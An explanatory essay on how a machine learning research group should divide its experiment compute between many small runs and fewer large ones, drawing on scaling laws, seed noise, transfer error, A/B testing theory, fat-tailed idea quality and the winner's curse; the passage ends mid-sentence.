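# How many machine learning experiments to run, and how large, when small runs can mislead

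## What is being divided, and why can a small run mislead?

Machine learning researchers find out what works mostly by experiment. They change one thing about how they build or train a model, train the changed version, and compare it with a version that lacks the change. Every such run uses compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform. A research group's experiment budget is the limited compute it has for research runs in a given period, such as a month or a year. This budget excludes the final training run, the long one that produces the model a company releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that experiments and other development work took most of the research compute at the three companies they studied.

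If every experiment has the same size, one identity governs the budget:

experiment budget = number of runs × run size

Run size here means the compute that one experiment uses. It is often given as a fraction of a frontier training run, which is a run at the scale of the largest current models. A group whose compute budget equals one frontier run can train one model at full size, a hundred at 1% of that compute, or ten thousand at 0.01%. More runs let the group test more ideas or repeat tests of the same idea, while larger runs more closely resemble the model it ultimately wants to improve. The choice depends on how much the group can learn from a run of each size.

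### One idea, from a small test to a frontier run

Suppose a researcher proposes a new optimiser for training language models. A language model has adjustable numbers called parameters: millions in a small research model, hundreds of billions or more in the largest. During training, the model is given text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. The optimiser uses the prediction errors to make small adjustments to the parameters. For years the usual optimiser has been AdamW.

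Training two frontier models, one with each optimiser, would answer the question almost directly. But *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer can typically afford to train a model of that size only once. The group therefore does a proxy run, which is a small run used to predict what would happen at a larger scale.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, made such a comparison between AdamW and ten rivals. They trained models of about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 20, 40, 80 or 160 tokens per parameter. They compared the optimisers' final loss on held-out text and the number of tokens each needed to reach a given loss. An optimiser that needs half as many tokens as AdamW has a speedup of two.

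Much of the work in a comparison like this goes into tuning hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before the run. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters; weight decay pulls them towards zero; the batch size is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. Settings that suit AdamW may not suit another optimiser, and the other optimiser can look better only because nobody tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore searched separately for each optimiser at the smaller sizes, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. At 1.2 billion parameters they extrapolated the settings from the smaller models instead of searching, so even their largest runs depended partly on small ones.

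The group now has a few small models and a winner. It may adopt the winner at once, or it may first train at several sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to model size, training data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal model with unlimited data would still have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too few training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. With one fitted curve per optimiser, the group can predict which optimiser should have the lower loss at frontier scale and use it for the final run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Signal and Noise* that developers routinely measure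 at small scales and then hope that the trend holds for large models.

### Why a model ten times larger costs a hundred times more

The price of a run follows from a count of arithmetic operations. To process one token, a model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, or four operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the total at about six operations per parameter per training token:

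C ≈ 6 × N × D

By this rule, Hoffmann and colleagues needed about 6 × 10²³ operations to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

If the number of training tokens, D, stays fixed, a model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute to train. But Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from more than 400 training runs that the best way to use a growing compute budget is to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Ten times the parameters then requires ten times the tokens, and so a hundred times the compute. The figures below assume 20 tokens per parameter.

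| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.6 billion | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ | 100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² | 10,000 |
| 130 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1,000,000 |

Kaplan and colleagues earlier recommended growing data much more slowly than parameters, so that a tenfold larger model would need only about 23 times the compute. Researchers have since moved to growing the two in equal proportion.

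The compute needed for a run rises with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. An experiment at 1% of frontier compute therefore still uses a model with a tenth of the frontier model's parameters, and one at 0.01% uses a model with a hundredth.

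The rule is an estimate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, and the computation that depends on the length of the text in view. Each operation also probably costs more money in experiments than in final training. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

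### Seed noise and transfer error

Two runs with identical settings rarely end at the same loss, because the parameters start from random values and the training text arrives in a random order. A number called the seed determines each of these random choices, and the variation they cause between runs is called seed noise. Heineman and colleagues measured it by training twenty models with a billion parameters each, ten that differed only in their starting values and ten that differed only in data order. Averaging the results of repeated runs reduces this noise.

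Transfer error is the gap between an idea's true effect at small scale and its true effect at frontier scale. An effect is "true" here if it is averaged over endless repetitions, so that seed noise cancels out. If the new optimiser helps a small model more than a large one, the small run has measured a real effect, but the decision depends on the effect at frontier scale.

Repeating a small experiment reduces the noise in its result but not the transfer error, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the new optimiser lowers the loss relative to AdamW by 0.03 on average in a small model and by 0.01 in a frontier model, so the transfer error is 0.02. Suppose also that the group already knows AdamW's loss at the small size precisely, and that results from single runs with the new optimiser have a standard deviation of 0.02. One run may then show anything from a loss 0.01 worse than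 AdamW's to one 0.07 better. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.02/√10, or about 0.006, and will nearly always show an improvement between 0.017 and 0.043. Averaging a hundred runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.002, but the transfer error is still 0.02.

Repetition has even done some harm here, because after ten runs the group would confidently rule out the frontier figure of 0.01, which it could not rule out after one. Whether that leads to a bad decision depends on the new optimiser's drawbacks. If it has none, the group should adopt it either way. If it slows each training step enough to raise the loss by 0.02, the small runs would still show a net improvement of 0.01, but the frontier model's loss would be 0.01 worse.

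König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, make the same separation in the language of causal inference. They define the effect of a change as the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it, for a particular training recipe. Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate of that effect is reliable, and researchers can ensure it by training enough proxy models. External validity concerns whether the effect is the same for the small recipe and the large one. They stress that proxy models alone cannot establish this, so researchers have to train larger models to check. Scaling laws have the same problem, because using one at frontier scale assumes that the fitted curve continues past the last data point.

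Transfer error also runs in the other direction, since some techniques do nothing for small models but help large ones a good deal. In interviews published as Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher at a leading AI company gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The researcher said it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Errors of this kind are harder to catch, because a group that wrongly drops a technique never trains the large model that would reveal the mistake. A group that wrongly adopts one may notice when its frontier run disappoints.

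Poor tuning fits neither definition neatly. Ten runs with different seeds but the same badly chosen learning rate will all understate how well the new optimiser works. More repeats won't fix this, but searching a wider range of learning rates at the same small size will. The group should therefore treat poor tuning as a flaw in measuring the small-scale effect, and fix it at that scale before asking whether the effect transfers.

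### The smallest informative run and the efficient run size

A group runs an experiment to decide something, so the experiment is worth however much it is expected to improve the decision. An experiment that could not change the decision is worth nothing, however accurately it measures. Suppose the group would keep AdamW if it had no evidence, and trusts a 4-million-parameter model so little that even an excellent result for an alternative at that size would not change its mind. Running the experiment would then be a waste, even though it takes little compute.

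The smallest informative run is the run size below which a result hardly changes which decision is best. The efficient run size is the one that gives the most value per unit of compute, and it has a formal counterpart in the literature on online experiments. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) consider a company, Netflix, that divides a fixed pool of users among tests of possible product changes. They write f(n) for the expected return from testing one idea on n users and then making the best decision that the result allows. The efficient test size is the n at which f(n)/n is greatest. For training runs, compute takes the place of users. More users only reduce noise, but a larger run also brings the experiment closer to the frontier and so usually reduces transfer error.

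The two sizes can differ. In the following invented example, a frontier-size test of one idea has a value of 100, and smaller tests have lower values.

| Run size (share of a frontier run) | Value of one run | Value per 1% of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 |

Runs start to be informative at around 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, but the efficient size is 1%. With a budget of 10% of a frontier run, the group could make a hundred runs at the smallest informative size for a total value of 100, ten runs at the efficient size for 300, or a single larger run for 80. This assumes it has enough separate ideas of similar promise to fill the runs. From the smallest informative size up to the efficient size, value grows faster than run size, so larger runs get more from the same budget. A group that asks only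 how small a run can be and still be informative will tend to make its runs too small.

Both sizes depend on the decision being made. A change with a large effect that barely varies with scale can be tested in a much smaller run than a subtle change can.

### More researchers, the same compute

For most of the field's history, people's time limited small experiments more than chips did. Forethought's interviewees said that small experiments are typically constrained by the time needed to write the code. AI agents that write code and run experiments loosen that limit. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a team of such agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they write that adding more agents is far easier and cheaper than adding humans, and suggest that thousands could in principle work in parallel. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents were putting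 in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit once other bottlenecks ease.

Copies of a program can multiply faster than the chips needed for experiments. Forethought asked its five interviewees to imagine that 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. Research labour would increase 900-fold, while compute for experiments would grow only at its usual rate. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The scenario was generous in assuming extra chips to run the copies, because in practice those chips could have run experiments.

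If every researcher, human or automated, keeps making as many runs as before, adding researchers on the same budget makes each run smaller. By the budget identity, 900 times as many runs means each is 1/900 the size, and by the cost rule each model has 1/30 of the parameters. If that is below the smallest informative run, the extra experiments change no decisions. The group can avoid this by having researchers share runs and think more about each one, but then the additional researchers must find something useful to contribute besides more training. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, states the general condition that more research inputs speed up progress only as far as the work divides into different useful tasks.

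## When do a few large experiments beat many small ones?

Internet companies such as Netflix face this choice when they run A/B tests, in which they show a change to a random group of users and compare them with users who still see the old version. If each user can take part in only one test at a time, a company must decide how many ideas to test and how many users to give each one. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) turned that decision into an optimisation problem, which they named the A/B testing problem, in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*.

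The company has a list of ideas and a pool of N users, or units. Each idea has a true quality, which is the gain from adopting it, or the harm if negative. The company doesn't know the quality of any particular idea beforehand, but it knows from past experiments how quality varies across ideas. This distribution is called the prior. A test on n units returns the true quality plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ²/n, where σ is the noise in a single unit's result. After all the tests, the company adopts every idea whose expected quality is positive given the results, and its total gain is the sum of their true qualities. In the basic version, tests use no resources other than units, and the gain from one idea does not depend on which others the company adopts.

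This description best fits a research group when a unit is one small training run and a test of n units is the same run repeated with n different seeds. The model leaves out transfer error, so the only advantage of a larger test in the model is precision.

### What a test of a given size is worth

Suppose that ideas are harmful on average, so that the group would leave an untested one out. Sudijono and colleagues consider this realistic for mature products, where people have already found most of the easy gains. The test result shifts the group's estimate of the idea's quality. If the new estimate is above zero, the group adopts the idea and expects to gain that amount. If it stays below zero, the group does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing. The value of a test, f(n), is the average over all the results that might come back:

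f(n) = average of max(new estimate, 0)

For ideas that are good on average, the group would also subtract what it could have earned by adopting them untested.

Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, worked out f(n) exactly for a prior that follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write M for the mean quality, s for its standard deviation (the "spread") and m for M/s. Then:

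θ = s² / (s² + σ²/n)

f(n) = s × [√θ × φ(m/√θ) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/√θ)]

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. θ is the share of the variation in test results that comes from real differences between ideas. θ is close to 0 for a tiny test, whose results are nearly all noise, and close to 1 for a huge one.

The formula comes from how the group updates its estimate after a test. The new estimate is θ times the result plus (1 − θ) times M, so a noisy result moves it only a little way from M. Before the test, the group can work out that the new estimate will follow a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation s√θ, and f(n) averages the part of that distribution that lies above zero.

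Azevedo and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that has 1,000 business units, such as shops, and measures quality as the percentage gain in revenue. The prior mean is −5 and the spread is 5, so about one idea in six would raise revenue. With noise of 30, θ is n/(n + 36).

A test on 10 shops gives the new estimate a standard deviation of 2.3. The estimate starts at −5 and must rise above zero, more than two standard deviations away, before the firm adopts the idea, so only 1.6% of such tests lead to adoption. With 38 shops, the standard deviation is 3.6 and 8.1% of tests lead to adoption. The larger test uses a little under four times as many shops but leads to five times as many adoptions, and it is worth ten times as much because the adopted ideas also tend to have higher estimates. f first curves upward because a very small test almost never changes the decision, and each added unit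 makes a change more likely.

The curve cannot keep steepening, since even perfect knowledge of one idea would be worth only 0.42 here. A test on all 1,000 shops already achieves 95% of that. The mistakes that remain after a large test concern ideas with a quality near zero, and getting those wrong costs little. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an early draft of the paper on fat tails, proved that the gain from one more unit eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n², whatever the detailed shape of the prior. For a normal prior, the point where the curve stops steepening is at

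n = σ²/(8s²) × [m² − 1 + √(m⁴ + 14m² + 1)]

which is 18 shops in the example.

### How many tests to run

The efficient size, x*, is the n at which value per unit, f(n)/n, peaks. It lies beyond the point where the curve of f stops steepening, because value per unit keeps rising for a while after that. In the example, x* is 37.5, or about 38.

Sudijono and colleagues proved that, with a normal prior and more ideas than N units can test at x* units each, the best plan is to run about N/x* tests of that size and leave the other ideas untested. On a graph of f, the curve never rises above the straight line from the origin that touches it at x*, so no test has a higher value per unit than one of size x*. The total value of N units is therefore at most N × f(x*)/x*, however they are divided, and tests of size x* reach that limit.

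The table applies the formula to several ways of dividing the 1,000 shops.

| Tests | Shops in each | Chance of adopting a tested idea | Value of one test | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.4% | 0.396 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 100 | 12.2% | 0.258 | 2.58 |
| 26 | 38 | 8.1% | 0.133 | 3.45 |
| 55 | 18 | 4.2% | 0.049 | 2.68 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6% | 0.013 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | under one in a billion | almost 0 | almost 0 |

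In this model, a firm with 100 ideas that look equally promising beforehand gets the largest total gain by testing any 26 of them. Testing all 100 would give it less than half that gain, and putting all its resources into one thorough test would give it about a ninth.

If the firm had only ten ideas, it should test each on 100 shops, because the curve flattens past x* and an even split is therefore best. If it had fewer than 38 shops, it should use them all on a single idea. The total grows in proportion to the pool of shops as long as untested ideas remain, and more slowly once they run out. Ideas beyond N/x* add nothing, and neither do researchers who only contribute more ideas of the same kind.

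Most organisations instead choose test sizes with a power calculation, in which the experimenter names the smallest effect worth detecting and makes the test large enough to detect it with a fixed probability, usually 80%. To detect a 2.5% gain, the firm in the example would need about 890 of its 1,000 shops, so it could test only one idea. Azevedo and colleagues compared this method with choosing the most profitable size, for a firm that has a single idea and pays for each shop it uses. If using all 1,000 shops would cost 1% of revenue, the best size is 110 shops, for a profit of 0.16% of revenue. The power calculation, combined with the usual significance test, leads to a loss of 0.54%. If using all 1,000 would cost 5% of revenue, the firm should not test at all, since even tests of the efficient size earn only 3.5% for every 1,000 shops. Azevedo and colleagues add that the power calculation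 makes the test too large here because of the figures they chose. It could as easily make the test too small, since it takes no account of the prior or of what the units could earn elsewhere.

The group's goal also matters. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (Yang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) divides a fixed pool so that the experiment most likely to miss a real effect is as unlikely to miss it as possible. Each experiment receives units in proportion to the square of the ratio between its noise and the effect it needs to detect, so every experiment gets some. With 100 similar ideas and 1,000 shops, that means ten shops each and a total value of 1.33. The rule makes sense for a company that has committed to running every experiment and wants a fair chance for each, but a research group that only wants the largest total gain should drop some ideas.

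Individual researchers may resist smaller tests. Sudijono and colleagues point out that an idea passes more easily in a larger test, so its proposer wants as many units as possible, while the organisation does better with smaller tests. In the example, using all 1,000 shops instead of 38 nearly doubles the proposer's chance of success but loses the firm most of its total gain. They found this incentive to be weak at Netflix, where the chance of passing soon levels off as tests grow.

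### What makes the efficient size large or small

For a normal prior, x* depends on the noise and on how promising and how varied the ideas are. It is proportional to σ², so halving the noise cuts it to a quarter, from 38 shops to about 9 in the example. Doubling the spread cuts x* to about a tenth, while doubling the average harm nearly triples it. The table gives the formula's results when the noise is 30 and there are plenty of ideas.

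| Mean quality | Spread of quality | Efficient size x* | Total value from 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 105 | 0.14 |
| −5 | 5 | 38 | 3.5 |
| −5 | 10 | 3.5 | 140 |

A few large tests are best when most ideas are bad and they differ little in quality. An organisation then needs strong evidence before it adopts any of them, and small tests cannot provide it. When quality varies a lot, some ideas are so good that even a rough measurement reveals them. Doubling the spread makes the programme forty times as valuable, even though the average idea is just as harmful. Using the pool fully then takes nearly 290 ideas. Sudijono and colleagues conclude that an organisation that cannot raise the average quality of its ideas can try to make them more diverse.

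Whether small or large tests work better therefore depends on the group's own record. A team making small adjustments to a training recipe that others have refined for years is probably close to the top row. A team exploring a new kind of training, where some changes fail badly and others help a lot, is closer to the bottom row.

### When a little information is worth almost nothing

In the example, a test on one shop is worth less than a ten-billionth of a percent of revenue. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that under fairly general conditions, not just with normal distributions, the value of information has a slope of zero at the point where the decision-maker has none. Someone who starts with a clear preference for one option will nearly always keep it after seeing weak evidence, and evidence that doesn't change the choice has no value. The value per unit of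 information therefore rises at first, which gives experiments a minimum efficient scale.

The argument needs a clear initial preference. If the prior mean is exactly zero, the group has no reason to favour adopting an idea or leaving it out, and the slightest evidence is enough to tip the balance. The formula for f(n) reduces to

f(n) = s√θ × φ(0) ≈ 0.4 × s√θ

For small n, f(n) grows with the square root of n. The curve is steepest at the start and then flattens, so f(n)/n is greatest at the smallest possible n and there is no minimum size for a test. If the firm's ideas had a mean quality of zero and the same spread and noise as before, one test on 1,000 shops would be worth 2.0, ten tests on 100 shops each would be worth 17, a hundred tests on 10 would be worth 93, and a thousand tests on one would be worth 328. The firm should then test every idea it has, even if each gets only one shop.

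This result disappears if each test has any fixed overhead, such as the time a researcher needs to write the code. With an overhead of 0.5 per test, in the same units as the gains, the best size is about 8 shops and the firm would run 125 tests. The result also disappears, but gradually, as the mean drops below zero. When the mean is close to zero compared with the spread, x* is roughly proportional to the square of the mean, so an organisation whose average idea is only slightly harmful can use very small tests.

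The Radner–Stiglitz result can also fail even when the group has a clear preference. Faint evidence can still be valuable if it occasionally comes from an idea good enough to stand out even through heavy noise. Azevedo and colleagues explain in the 2018 draft that Radner and Stiglitz in effect ruled out such ideas by assuming that quality has upper and lower limits. They cite a 2002 paper in which Hector Chade and Edward Schlee had already argued that the result's conditions could be restrictive.

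### Very large successes favour many small tests

Whether small tests can find enough of these exceptional ideas depends on how rare the ideas are. In a fat-tailed distribution, the share of ideas with quality above a high level δ falls in proportion to δ^−α, where α is the tail index. A lower α means fatter tails. Doubling δ cuts the share to an eighth if α is 3, but only to half if α is 1. The tails of a normal distribution shrink faster than any such power of δ.

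Azevedo and colleagues give a rough calculation that shows where the dividing line falls. Suppose a firm runs small tests and adopts only ideas whose results are spectacular, say five standard errors above the mean. The standard error is σ/√n, so the firm will almost certainly find every idea that is truly more than seven standard errors above. To get the value of the test, add up the quality of all such ideas, weighted by how common they are:

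f(n) ∝ ∫ δ × δ^−(α+1) dδ, from 7σ/√n upwards

which gives

f(n) ∝ n^((α−1)/2)

If α is 3, f(n) is proportional to n, and the total value is the same however the firm divides its pool. If α is 2, f(n) is proportional to √n, so running four times as many tests at a quarter of the size halves the value of each test and doubles the total. If α is 5, f(n) is proportional to n², and the same change reduces the total to a quarter.

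The full theorem, for ideas that are harmful on average, confirms this. When α is below 3, the first unit of data has unlimited marginal value, and the best strategy is to test every idea. When α is above 3 and the pool is small, the firm should put all its units into some of the ideas. An equivalent condition is whether the third moment of quality, the average of its cube, is finite. It is finite when α is above 3 and infinite when α is below 3, because rare enormous values then dominate the average.

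Real improvements are limited. A search engine cannot succeed on more than all of its queries, and a language model's loss cannot fall below the unpredictability of text. So the condition can only describe tails over the range that matters in practice. Within that range, the size at which information becomes nearly worthless may be too small to matter.

Azevedo and colleagues applied the theory to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their 2018 draft used nearly 1,500 tests averaging about 20 million users each. The main measure was the share of queries on which users found what they wanted, and most changes barely affected it. The results had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the best one was a gain of 1.5%, more than twenty times as large. A normal distribution would practically never produce a gain that large. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo,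 Deng and colleagues, 2019) estimates a tail index of 1.31, far below 3.

The marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the main results from a version later than the 2018 draft. The best 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of Bing's past gains. If Bing tested 20% more ideas of the same quality with the same number of users, its productivity would rise by 17.05%, so making each test a sixth smaller would only slightly reduce the average gain per idea. Testing the extra ideas would be profitable even if each additional experiment had fixed costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

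Some of the apparent fatness of the tails might be error, because faulty experiments can produce a few enormous results, as Azevedo and colleagues warn. For instance, a change may make clicks easier to record and so appear to increase them. They removed every test that showed signs of such a fault. Machine learning experiments have the same problem, since a badly tuned baseline produces the kind of large apparent gain that an estimate of fat tails depends on. Azevedo and colleagues also tried to keep the ideas similar, because mixing promising ideas with poor ones would distort the estimated prior.

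The advice also varied with the measure, even within Bing. In the draft, the four short-term measures had tail indices between about 0.8 and 1.3, while two measures of long-term use had indices near 4. A company that judged its ideas by long-term use might therefore do better with large tests. Azevedo and colleagues caution against applying the Bing estimates to other settings and recommend that others fit a prior to their own past experiments.

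### Netflix, and the effect of costs

Ordinary, thin-tailed ideas need tests of some minimum size, but that size can be tiny compared with the pool of users, so the fat-tail theorem doesn't imply that they need large tests. Sudijono and colleagues found this at Netflix, where they fitted normal distributions to past results from three groups of experiments. In each group, the typical effect was close to zero and the spread around it was large by comparison. For one group, with a pool of 250 million users, they calculated the total value of testing different numbers of ideas. Netflix had used power calculations to choose a size of several million users per test. If tests cost nothing and the company had enough ideas of the usual quality, it would have done best to run several orders of magnitude more tests, each far smaller.

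Netflix did not have that many ideas, so additional ideas were worth more to it than additional users. Adding users brought rapidly diminishing returns, while adding ideas remained valuable well beyond the current number. When the three groups of experiments had to share the 250 million users, the best division gave them 112, 89 and 49 million. With that division, one more user would add the same value in any group, which is the general rule for dividing a pool among areas with different priors.

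Sudijono and colleagues also questioned the usual standard of proof. Many companies adopt an idea only if its one-sided p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a useless idea would do as well by luck less than 5% of the time. In the A/B testing problem, the best threshold depends on the prior and the size of the test. If the mean effect of ideas is zero, the best threshold is 0.5, so any positive result is enough. In the example with the shops and 38 units per test, it is about 0.17, and using 0.05 instead would lose 28% of the value. At Netflix, the best threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In simulations with a similar prior, using 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the possible gain, depending on the number of ideas and users.

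All this assumes that adopting an idea has no downside. If it has one, the group should adopt only ideas whose estimated quality exceeds that downside, which has the same effect as lowering the prior mean by that amount. In the example, a downside of 5 lowers the mean from −5 to −10. The efficient size then rises from 38 to 105, and the gain from the 1,000 shops falls from 3.5 to 0.14. Such downsides are common in model training. A new technique may slow down each step, and someone has to keep the extra code working with everything added later.

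The 0.05 threshold was right for Netflix if adopting an idea cost about nine times the average harm of an idea. Sudijono and colleagues very roughly estimated this cost as a year's work for several engineers, which they thought realistic for some ideas but not others. Without such a cost, the threshold would be justified only if the company treated losses as about 60 times as important as gains of the same size. Such a weighting is hard to defend as a general policy for a website, but it may be easier to defend for a frontier training run that a company can afford only once.

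A fixed cost per test also favours fewer, larger tests. If each test of the shops cost 0.05, the efficient size would be 56 and the firm would run about 18 tests for a net gain of 2.4. Sudijono and colleagues tried several fixed costs for Netflix, the highest ten times an amount they already considered economically significant. These costs lowered the best number of tests, but it was still at least several times the number the company was running. The researchers stress that costs are hard to measure and include the complexity that builds up as a company adds variants to its product.

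The basic problem also assumes that the group can adopt every good idea. Sometimes it can adopt only one. For example, a training run uses a single main optimiser, even if several alternatives would improve on the old one. The value of the set of tests is then the expected quality of the idea that looks best in them. If the firm in the example could adopt only one idea, its best plan would be about 20 tests on 50 shops each, for a total value of 2.2.

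## What changes when small runs are biased as well as noisy?

An A/B test tries an idea on the same kind of users who will later receive it, so analyzing the test requires only one error term, for noise. Small training runs also need a term for transfer error, because they test an idea at a smaller scale than the one where it will be used.

### A limit that repetition cannot lift

Suppose a group tests each idea k times at one run size and averages the results. Then:

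measured effect = true frontier effect + transfer error + seed noise

Across ideas, the true frontier effect has a standard deviation of s, the spread. The transfer error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, which usually shrinks as runs get larger and is zero at frontier scale. The seed noise has a variance of σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. We assume for now that all three are normally distributed and independent.

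Predictive validity, r, is the correlation across ideas between the measured effect and the true frontier effect. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. The errors are independent of the true effect, so the covariance is just s², and the measured effects have a variance of s² + τ² + σ²/k. This gives:

r = s² / (s × √(s² + τ² + σ²/k)) = s / √(s² + τ² + σ²/k)

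As k grows, the noise term disappears and r approaches s/√(s² + τ²). More repeats cannot take it any higher.

In an invented example, the true effects of different optimisers on the loss have a spread of 0.01, and τ and σ are both 0.02. Then r is 0.33 with one run per idea, 0.43 with ten and 0.445 with a hundred, and more runs can't raise it above 0.447. If somewhat larger runs halved τ, ten runs per idea would give an r of 0.65.

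The group could easily miss the problem because its ranking would look very reliable. If it tested every idea ten times and then repeated the exercise with new seeds, the two sets of results would have a correlation of 0.93, even though the ranking's correlation with the frontier ranking was only 0.43. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, draw the same distinction for drug research. They simulate laboratory tests whose output mixes a signal about patients with a signal peculiar to the test, which is repeatable but carries no information about patients.

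### The best of n ideas

Now suppose the group can adopt only one idea, as when choosing a main optimiser, and picks the one with the best measured effect. Let n be the number of ideas tested, and E(n) the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

The measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + τ² + σ²/k), which equals s/r. The winner's measured effect is therefore, on average, (s/r) × E(n) above that of the average idea. Only a share r² of this lead is real, because true differences between ideas account for a share r² of the variance in measured effects. The expected true gain over the average idea is:

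r² × (s/r) × E(n) = s × r × E(n)

Breeders have long used this relation to predict how much a crop will improve when they select the best plants. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* traces it to a paper by Cochran and calls it one of the most important contributions of quantitative genetics to practical breeding. A breeder can replicate trials to increase the accuracy of selection, r, or test more candidates to increase its intensity, E(n) (*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles*).

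E(n) grows slowly. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws as 3.078, and of a hundred draws as 5.015. By symmetry, E(n) is half the gap, so it is 1.54 for ten ideas, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand and 3.85 for ten thousand. Going from ten ideas to ten thousand therefore multiplies the gain by only two and a half if r stays the same. On a fixed budget, r falls because each run has to be smaller.

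### Dividing up one frontier run

The values of r in the next table are invented. The group has the compute of one frontier run and tests each idea once. Gains are in units of s.

| Runs | Size of each (share of a frontier run) | r | E(n) | Winner's true gain | Winner's measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.7 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 8.1 |
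| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.15 | 3.85 | 0.58 | 26 |

A hundred runs give the largest true gain. These gains are relative to the average idea, so if the average idea does harm of size s, the group should subtract 1 from each gain. A hundred runs are still best, with a gain of 0.76. The winner of the 10,000 smallest runs would have an expected effect of −0.42, so the group would keep its existing method, and those runs would have been too small to be informative.

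The measured gains in the table rise as the runs get smaller, so a group that believed them would choose the smallest runs. With those runs, only 2% of the winner's measured gain is real, compared with 81% with ten large runs. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. It matters more as searches become automated. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) notes that AI agents now search for training recipes and report the best of many short trials.

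Retesting the winner with new seeds removes the part of the overestimate caused by noise, but not the part caused by transfer error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a related result for models fitted to past data. In its example, the model fits accurately, the data come from randomised treatments, and separate samples are used for choosing and evaluating. The winner's gain can still be entirely illusory, because the model is wrong where there is little data. Researchers who use small runs have no data at all from frontier scale when they choose.

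A group that knew r could correct the overestimate by multiplying the winner's lead over the average idea by r². If r is the same for every idea, the same idea still wins, and the correction affects only whether it looks good enough to adopt. In practice the group has to estimate the correction. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that common corrections make an estimate more variable, sometimes so much that the experimenter can no longer be confident about whether the winner should replace the existing policy.

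### When to enlarge the runs

Each time the group makes its runs ten times larger, it tests a tenth as many ideas, so E(n) falls. Going from 10,000 runs to 1,000 is worthwhile if r rises by more than 19%, and in the example it rises by 167%. Going from 1,000 to 100 requires a rise of more than 29%, and r rises by 75%. Going from 100 to 10 requires a rise of more than 63%, but r rises by only 29%, so the group should stop at 100 runs.

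The same reasoning gives a rule for small changes. With the budget fixed, making runs 1% larger means testing about 1% fewer ideas. For large n, E(n) is roughly √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of this expression has a slope of 1/(2 ln n) with respect to ln n, so 1% fewer ideas lowers E(n) by about 1/(2 ln n) per cent. The group should therefore enlarge its runs until a further 1% increase in size raises r by only

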